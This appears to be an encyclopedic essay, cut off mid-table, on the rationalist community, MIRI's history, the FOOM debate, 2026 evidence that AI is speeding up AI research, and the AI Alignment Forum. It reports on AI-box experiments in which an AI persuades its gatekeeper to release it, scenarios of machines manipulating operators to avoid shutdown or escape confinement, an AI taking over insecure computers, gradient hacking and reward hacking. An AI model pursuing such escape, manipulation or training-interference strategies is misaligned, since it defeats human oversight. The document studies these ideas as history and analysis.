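# The rationalist community, the AI Alignment Forum and the early case for AI existential risk

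## How an AI institute gave rise to the rationalist community

The rationalists are a loose community of people who try to reason and decide better, and who gather around LessWrong, a website that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Their name has no link with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. For years LessWrong was also one of the main places where people argued that advanced AI could end humanity. The study of cognitive bias and the concern about superhuman machines came together mostly for historical reasons. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, and after several years of getting few people interested in its work, he turned to teaching people how to think.

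AI existential risk is the risk that AI causes humanity to go extinct or permanently lose control of its future. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Yudkowsky's circle worked on a version of this problem under the older name Friendly AI, which meant a self-improving AI whose goals would stay good for humanity however capable it became. Effective altruism, which became part of this history around 2011, is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

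### Worries older than the community

Fear of AI predates the rationalists. In a 1960 essay, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that "the dominance of the machine" would draw nearer as machines grew more efficient. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes the essay and traces the present idea of existential risk from AI to cybernetics and to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits.

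The British mathematician I. J. Good argued that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, which could then design a better one still. In 1965 he named the result an "intelligence explosion". He had made the argument by 1959, along with the condition that SIAI would later focus on: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." Luke Muehlhauser, who ran SIAI in 2012, included the 1959 passage in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted that year under the username lukeprog (2012). The timeline runs from 1863, when Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines, to 1993. Muehlhauser called it incomplete, and it omits Wiener.

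Earlier writers had already made many of the arguments that rationalists later made. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people quickly and at some stage to take control. In 1970 I. J. Good explained why switching off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to attend to the machine's motivation. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued similarly against confining such a machine, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually give them helpful advice that also led to the prisoner's release.

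When another LessWrong user doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, lukeprog replied that knowing the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". Good had also wanted an association to study the whole question. Thirty years later, SIAI was something like that association, although its founders started it for a different purpose.

### From building the machine to fearing it

During the 1990s the discussion moved to mailing lists. The extropians list, for people with transhumanist interests, opened in 1991, and Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later publicly developed ideas that members had first raised there. Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a general intelligence, and in 1998 he wrote the first version of a design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI". In a May 2000 Foresight Institute notice, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described the new version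 as an account of how to build a general intelligence, including the special problems of a "seed" AI, which can understand and rewrite its own source code.

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, founded SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings cited in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2001 SIAI launched a programming language, Flare, to help with this work, but cancelled it two years later.

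The institute's early sympathisers met on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk that had started that February. At least some members of one venue went on to join the next. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows one prolific contributor from Extropians (1997 to 2003) to SL4 (2002 to 2008) and then to LessWrong. In the same period Yudkowsky ran his AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who only had to keep refusing to let it out. The first three gatekeepers, two in 2002 and one in 2005, let it out. The experiments gave people a way to test Vinge's point about confinement themselves, and at least one other SL4 member did, though three conversations between humans are weak evidence about machines.

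The word "Friendly" was in SIAI's mission from the start, so its founders had given some thought to danger. Yudkowsky later criticized himself for having thought about it without believing in it. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He had been arguing that a careful project should press on because careless rivals would otherwise build AI first. He now held that nobody should proceed without positively knowing that it was safe, and that being the best available project was no protection. On his personal website, he has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

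Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments under the essay. He argued that SIAI was one small group among many, and that it had chosen a harder version of the problem and ruled out some of the methods for solving it. He thought it would probably not finish first, and that its work would then probably not matter. He preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if that fell well short of proof. Vladimir Nesov, another reader, replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know the plan leads to a good outcome. They disagreed about whether partial safety is worth having, and Legg's position depends on a forecast about who will build powerful AI first.

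A recollection written six years afterwards, in a confessional style, needs supporting evidence from the time, and some exists. In May 2004 the institute's new executive director, Emerson (2004), told supporters in *The SIAI Voice* that SIAI would not start a project with major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. That puts the turn to risk a year or more before 2005, the date that people often give. But the turn was only partial, because in the same bulletin Emerson announced that SIAI meant to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks). He said that the design was close to completion and that SIAI was recruiting programmers to join the two it had, one of whom was Yudkowsky. SIAI was also looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards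 Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary".

In 2005 the concern became public. SIAI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February and gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that Bostrom co-edited. That winter the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations, ten times the sum that SIAI had hoped to match in 2004, and in May 2006 SIAI held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford. ("Singularity", in SIAI's usage, meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.) The summits ran every year until 2012. The official mission changed more slowly, as the wording collected by Timelines makes plain:

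| Years | Official mission, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and foster a research community around it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI; otherwise raise humanity's odds of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact"; build one only "as necessary" |

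Yudkowsky kept the older ambition longer than the table suggests. In 2011 he still thought a self-improving AI was humanity's best way to survive with its values intact.

Fearing AI did not yet mean asking governments to stop it. When Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called for regulation in 2003, Yudkowsky challenged him to name a single enforceable rule that would make a safe outcome more likely, and said that no proponent of regulation had yet been able to. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate.

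### Why the institute taught reasoning

The first reason was recruitment. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that SIAI needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. Another reason was his own experience. By his account, he had spent six years failing to change his mind when he should have, and he ends *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* by saying that his "training as a rationalist" began when he realized this.

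He gave his fullest explanation in 2011. He said that after some years of failing to get other people involved in AI research, he had realised he would have to go back and explain the basics they needed to follow the advanced arguments. He joked that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless the audience had heard of scope insensitivity (feeling about as strongly over a few victims as over a vast number) and the affect heuristic (judging a thing by the emotion it stirs). People also had to ask how much good one extra unit of effort could be expected to do. On this view, anyone relying on untrained intuition would pass over AI risk because it is abstract and enormous and has no identifiable victims. He added that SIAI had been growing faster since he started on the basics.

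Yudkowsky took the same argument to SIAI's own conference. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on his talk that year, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", in which he discussed the conjunction fallacy, where people find a story more believable as it gains details, although each added detail makes it less probable. The reporter thought the example ridiculous, since "plausible" and "probable" are different words. More awkwardly for Yudkowsky, the lesson also applies to his own side. Although scope insensitivity is a reason to take AI risk more seriously than intuition suggests, the conjunction fallacy is a reason to distrust any long, vivid story about how AI will take over. Training in reasoning would therefore not necessarily lead people to his conclusion, even if he expected it to.

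Yudkowsky began teaching on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom among its early contributors. Over the next two and a half years Yudkowsky wrote the long series of essays that became known as the Sequences, finishing in April 2009. They cover probability and changing one's mind, as well as quantum physics and the foundations of ethics. In *Rat Traps*, a critical look back at rationalist writing, Han calls them the community's foundational texts and finds them by turns galvanising and condescending. AI came up often, and in late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length on the blog over how fast an AI could improve itself.

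### LessWrong and its ban on AI

Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias provided the initial material for LessWrong, which launched in a test version in late February 2009 and opened to other authors on 5 March. Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, backed the site. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and early users needed 20 points of "karma" from those votes to post in the main area. LessWrong described itself as devoted to "refining the art of human rationality", with no mention of AI in the description.

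AI was off limits for LessWrong's first two months. According to the site's wiki entry *Topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009. Regulars began calling these subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and SIAI "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

The notice to users cited the risk of topic drift while the site was getting established. Yudkowsky had given a fuller explanation beforehand on Overcoming Bias, where he admitted that he had been writing too much about the singularity and feared that a forum meant for a general audience would shrink to a single subject. He also thought that the prospect of finally building Friendly AI made every preliminary job look dull. He openly acknowledged ulterior motives as well. Years of trying to launch a singularity movement directly had gained little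 traction, so he planned to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. This would work only if the teaching was honest and worth having for its own sake.

SIAI's own review of 2009 described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and many of the institute's visiting fellows had first discovered it there. Yudkowsky had explained the plan to the people he hoped to recruit before the site opened, and the ban lasted only as long as he had said it would. Both facts count against the understandable suspicion that this was recruitment by stealth. By the time Han came across the rationalist blogs in 2015, the writers were arguing about decision theory, social status and how to memorise things, and AI was a conspicuous worry but only one among many.

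Over the next few years the teaching and the AI research were split between separate organisations. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, took its name in 2012. In December of that year Singularity University, which was unrelated to SIAI, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. On 30 January 2013 SIAI announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had thought as early as 2009 that the old name might have to change, because the public had come to understand "singularity" in other senses. In April 2013 Muehlhauser said that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

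By 2015, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017 and opened the AI Alignment Forum, for technical research, the following year.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Outsiders often take rationalists and effective altruists for one group, and their membership overlaps. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry lists existential risk and cognitive bias among the community's interests, and Amy Willey Labenz, who produced the last three Singularity Summits, later organised the effective altruists' main conference in some years. The two groups also share a way of arguing. Yudkowsky liked the old example of a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen, when an extra hour at the law firm would pay for five people to serve, and an effective altruist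 would make the same calculation.

Effective altruists share the goal of doing as much good as possible, and many pursue it through global health or animal welfare and have no particular interest in AI. Rationalists are instead connected by a set of habits and a body of writing, and a person can value both without giving anything to charity.

The shared way of arguing did not guarantee agreement about SIAI either. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. In 2016, however, Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, supported both halves of Yudkowsky's original project. It gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years for general support and MIRI $500,000, but noted that it had "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed from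 MIRI.

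## The FOOM debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

FOOM, which is not an acronym, is when one AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than humans. The supposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that makes AI, so each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky thought FOOM was reasonably likely as long as civilisation did not collapse first, while Hanson thought it was quite unlikely. They debated it in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

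The two men debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI later collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in a free ebook of about 730 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which also included a new technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson responded to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom".

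The statistician Olle Häggström (2013) summarised the two positions in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*. Both men expected the future to look very different from the present. Hanson thought people would learn to run copies of human brains as software, and that these cheap copied minds would quickly transform the labour market. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that AIs would become ever smarter in a spiral that might last only weeks or even hours before one of them could take over the world. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing, though not on every point.

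Yudkowsky's case comes down to four premises:

- AI can improve the making of AI.
- The returns stay high, so that one improvement keeps leading to another.
- The gains stay inside one project.
- The resulting system's goals are hard to get right.

### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began by describing something like FOOM without AI. On 12 November 2008 he asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists reviewing the business plan of a fictional company called UberTool. UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its toolmakers more productive. It will work in secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

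Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that spent years trying to do this, and their 1968 demonstration introduced the public to the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, this group should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson asked why anyone should believe that a small team of AIs would pull far ahead in this way.

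Yudkowsky based his reply on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He argued that an AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would change the designer itself, whereas the mouse had not changed the brains of Engelbart's engineers. He thought recursivity, together with the way early wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

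Häggström tried to quantify the difference. If writing takes up 2% of research work, a perfect word processor can save at most 2% of the time, and the loop dies out. If the thinking inside an AI makes up 90% of the work, making it instantaneous would still leave the other 10%, so research could go at most ten times faster. An AI might get past that limit by finding ways to speed up everything else too, but Häggström could not see why the same argument would not apply to the word processor, and he was unsure that Yudkowsky had answered the point. A possible tenfold speed-up does make Engelbart a weak precedent, but it falls well short of a process with no limit.

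### Small insights, deep insights and the record of growth

Hanson thought Engelbart failed because tools need more than a few key ideas. They also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software demonstrated. If AI is like this, a project working alone will run short of ideas long before the rest of the world does. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how intelligence works to matter much more.

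Hanson also relied on economic history. He wrote that sets of tools sometimes improve one another unusually fast, but that such "storms" usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate. Häggström lists the jumps in growth as the arrival of the modern human brain, farming and industry, and says Hanson used their sizes and timing to predict a fourth.

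Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same history. He asked why an innovation much bigger than farming should have a smaller effect. He also wrote a dialogue in which two observers who have seen everything in the universe except a mind try to guess what the newly arrived humans might be able to do, and past trends don't help them. Häggström enjoyed the dialogue, but it reminded him of a favourite argument of cranks, that people laughed at Galileo too. He also thought Hanson's handful of growth jumps was too small a data set to extrapolate from. Both criticisms are fair, so history is a poor guide to how high the returns would be.

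Yudkowsky had once relied on a trend himself. In 1996, as a teenager, he assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs running on those computers did the research, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so all the doublings together would fit within four years. By 2008 he had distanced himself from this argument. He now thought better software was more likely than better chips to drive rapid AI progress, and that an AI in need of more hardware could take over poorly protected computers on the internet.

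### A worked example

A made-up example illustrates the disagreement over returns. Suppose the first improvement to an AI is worth 1 unit, and each improvement leads to another that is k times as large. If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never passes 2. If k is 1.1, the gains are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and the total reaches about 16 after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit. The total after n rounds is (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1), for any k other than 1.

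The outcome depends on whether k is above or below 1. At k = 0.9 the total can never pass 10, so a fairly small change in k separates a process that dies away from one that explodes. Hanson thought k was well below 1 for Engelbart's tools, and in his storms it starts high and then falls. Yudkowsky expected k to stay above 1 for a self-improving AI. The example also doesn't specify how long each round takes. If each takes a year, even k = 1.1 gives people plenty of time to react.

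Suppose a second project starts one round later with the same k of 1.1. When the leader has finished ten rounds, its total is 15.9 and the follower's is 13.6. The gap in units keeps growing, but the leader's percentage lead shrinks towards 10%. If the follower can copy the leader's results, it may catch up altogether. If it cannot, and its own k is only 0.5, its total will stay below 2 while the leader's passes 16. The leader's k is 1.1 in all of these cases, so being certain that self-improvement would explode is not enough to tell whether one project would pull far ahead.

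### Who would keep the gains

Hanson took up that question on 16 November, starting with companies that make lawnmowers and mobile phones. He listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A leader pulls away when past wins help it win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Competitors stay close when information leaks between them and they share technical standards. Trade between firms has a similar effect, because some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Firms that own shares in each other have less reason to care who wins.

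Hanson thought the historical record was encouraging. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the benefits of farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information "becoming much leakier".

Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added more, several of which favour a single winner. He pointed out that an AI that took over badly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs. He also thought sharing depends on what competitors want. Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate, especially if each hoped to be first to a great prize. So the two largely agreed on which conditions mattered but disagreed about how strong each would be for AI.

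Their dispute over goals began with a misunderstanding. Hanson had written as though an "unfriendly" innovation was one that let a single competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's final values and behaviour. He said a mind more powerful than any other could be Friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

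The correction matters because Hanson's main reassurance was about power. He argued that if no project gets far ahead, no single system's goals will determine everyone's future. He also noted that small teams had suddenly gained disproportionate power before, and said he was sure the people around those teams had judged their intentions in the usual human ways. Under Yudkowsky's definition, several evenly matched AIs could still be a disaster if none of them cared about people.

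### What deep learning changed

In 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had advanced much faster and earlier in the 2010s than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than the claims he felt sure of. That reading is reasonable for the pace of progress, but the decade's gains came mostly from people training bigger networks and had little to do with an AI redesigning itself. The progress therefore supports his claim of high returns but weakens his account of where they would come from. Yudkowsky distinguishes between the two processes. He thinks that scaling up may carry a system a long way, and that FOOM follows once the system is well above the level of the most brilliant humans.

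There is now direct evidence that AI can improve AI development. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

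The size of the effect is much less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, an index of combined benchmark scores, has been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

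A doubled pace does not show that k is above 1. If progress doubled in speed and then stayed there, the line would be steeper but there would be no explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even staying there is harder than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on better methods. If better methods alone are to double overall progress, they have to arrive more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty she uses a range of 2 to 3.
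2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work. The speed-up in labour needed today may therefore be about 10 times, and it has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

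Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with the tenfold figure, but that figure depends heavily on the squaring step, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In all his models, coding agents alone speed up researchers more than twofold, assuming the new code is as good as the old. This supports a large effect but doesn't confirm Cotra's number.

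Cotra says that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which is the kind of evidence required to support Yudkowsky's premise about returns. The analysis of bottlenecks is what an outsider would most want to check, but Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with regret in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

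### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI but denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop that amplifies itself without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this, and thinks that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. In the terms of the worked example, he expects k to fall as the work goes on.

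Part of the friction comes from the research itself. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill. Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot from directing three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day, and he expects the AIs to run into the same problem. Finally, people will still decide who gets to use computing power worth billions of dollars. Lambert repeated the argument that September in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), adding that many insiders expect far more from self-improvement than it will deliver.

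METR's findings, published two months later, count against Lambert's view because a doubling of the pace departs from a straight trend line. But METR measured well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects AI to do best, and it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work. Cotra's account also differs from his picture of one person managing many agents. She compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. She thinks Anthropic could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people. If she is right, running out of tasks to delegate is less of a limit than Lambert supposes.

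### The leader's head start

So far the evidence favors Hanson on whether one project keeps the gains. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

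A gap of a few months between the leader and models that anyone can download is very different from one project getting far ahead of everyone else. But Raschka could only use public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in days stays the same, because when progress is twice as fast, three months brings as much of it as six did before. And if a takeoff lasted only weeks, a three-month lead would be more than enough for one project to get that far ahead.

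Anthropic can also be compared with UberTool, Hanson's invented company. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic sells its models widely, and its competitors can study them. Yet it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close together, but Anthropic, a leading company, was trying to prevent them.

None of these measurements settles whether an AI's goals are hard to get right. AI research can speed up while catastrophic risk stays low, at least for a while. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

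Hanson was still unworried when he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2024. He put the chance of AI doom below 1%, while Shapira put it at around 50%. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson nonetheless predicts that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth, though not necessarily within our lifetimes, and that the Earth's rulers are unlikely to be much like us. Much of the gap between Hanson's and Shapira's estimates may therefore come from how soon each expects this change and whether each counts a slow handover to machines as doom.

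## The AI Alignment Forum and what the field took from it

The FOOM debate left open how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. MIRI's researchers were working on that problem, and for several months they discussed it on a private website. In March 2015 MIRI opened the site to the public as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Patrick LaVictoire wrote in the welcome post that the forum was about value alignment, including the danger that a machine settles on a proxy for the intended goal. Most of the early posts were mathematical. Paul Christiano, for example, wrote about stable self-improvement as a research problem.

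The team behind LessWrong replaced this site in 2018 with the AI Alignment Forum, meant for a wider range of technical work. Raymond Arnold announced a test version on 10 July, and the finished site opened on 29 October, according to the history Pablo (2022) edited for the EA Forum. The team thought they might have started a conference or journal twenty years earlier, but that an online forum could offer faster and more thorough peer review. OpenAI and DeepMind already had research blogs, but no site hosted discussion among the 50 to 100 people who, by the team's count, worked in the field.

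### Who may post

Only members can post directly on the forum. Everything they write there also appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. A LessWrong post or comment appears on the forum only if a member or moderator promotes it. The LessWrong team runs both sites, which share accounts but keep separate karma scores. At launch, the team planned to let one moderator each at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley invite members.

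Non-members can also submit work for review. They then see a notice, *AF Non Member Submission Success*, which says they will get a decision within three days. Until then, the public can read the piece on LessWrong.

Membership is much harder to get. An early reply to *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* lists the expected routes: write LessWrong comments good enough for promotion, do alignment work that the organisers already know and like, or attend a suitable event. A job in alignment is not enough. In 2021 a researcher complained, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, that the moderators had refused an application after "a long and opaque process". The researcher had co-written a post on the forum summarising 70 papers on interpretable machine learning, but could not answer the comments there.

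Replying to that complaint, a moderator explained that the team almost never invites anyone without a long record of alignment work that it considers good. Members can promote other people's writing, so the team thinks of them more as curators than as authors. The team is deliberately strict, although outsiders lose the most when the forum misses good work. According to a comment under the forum's FAQ, in *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, researchers should be able to trust that everything on the forum will interest them, even if it misses some good work.

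The forum had 50 to 100 members at its launch. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*. Contributors need not be members, so these figures don't show how much the membership has grown, and newer figures are hard to find. The posts average about two a day. Before the launch, 34 invitees had predicted that they would write about one a day between them. They rated their interest in reading new theoretical work at 4.4 out of 5, and ordinary forecasting of general AI at only 2.2.

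### Three ways to incubate a field

People who call the rationalist community an incubator of AI safety may mean that someone there was the first to state an idea, that people there developed it, or that the community's writing drew researchers into the field. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

Gradient hacking is the possibility that a model with goals of its own could behave during training in ways that influence how training changes it. The idea came from a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) completed that June. Evan Hubinger named the idea and argued for it publicly in an October 2019 forum post called *Gradient hacking*. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the paper, worked at MIRI, so the footnote came from much the same circle as the post.

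The idea of gradient hacking has lasted. Conjecture, an alignment company, published a rebuttal, *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), whose author had tried and failed to build toy examples by hand. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists gradient hacking among the strategies that a sufficiently advanced misaligned model might pursue. The citation is good evidence that the idea has had influence beyond the forum, but it is no evidence that a model could do it.

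The best example of work developed within the community is Embedded Agency, a series that Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski began publishing when the forum launched. Textbook theories of rational choice usually treat the agent as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. Garrabrant and Demski asked what happens when the agent is part of the world it reasons about and can alter itself. MIRI presented the series as an introduction to its research, which had been going on for years. The forum gave that work readers and critics, but MIRI had employed the people who did it.

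The evidence on recruitment is broad but vague. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the AI publication Transformer, says that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with their decision to join the field. It does not name these researchers or say when they joined. SIAI's remarks about recruiting through LessWrong date from 2009, but they were the institute's account of its own success. Neither source shows how many of these people would have taken up AI safety anyway.

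Newcomers can now enter the field by other routes, so Yudkowsky's essays probably explain less about who is joining today than about who joined in 2010. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

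### Work from other places

In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned a general worry into a list of engineering problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with defining the field's technical agenda. The five problems were:

- negative side effects, where a system does damage on the way to its goal
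- reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing the job
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that they cannot check in full
- safe exploration, or how a system can try new things without doing harm
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning that it still works when conditions differ from those in training

A researcher can work on any of these without believing in FOOM or visiting LessWrong. But the paper still had some ties to the community. Roytburg and Miller trace the concerns behind it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, had been posting on MIRI's forum the year before.

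The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in the same year. Transformer names him among the few established academics who brought alignment to mainstream machine learning researchers. Rohin Shah, who worked at the centre, wrote and compiled another of the series that opened the forum. By 2018 the academic researchers and the rationalists were reading one another's work, so many later ideas are hard to attribute to one group.

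In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to map the whole literature as it stood just before ChatGPT. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with books, blogs, interviews and other material, but used only the posts and preprints for the main analysis. A language model converted each title and abstract into a set of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers, and an algorithm sorted them into five clusters. The researchers looked at who had written most in each cluster and then chose its name.

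| Cluster | Subject | Items | Most prolific author | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and theory | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | Preprints |
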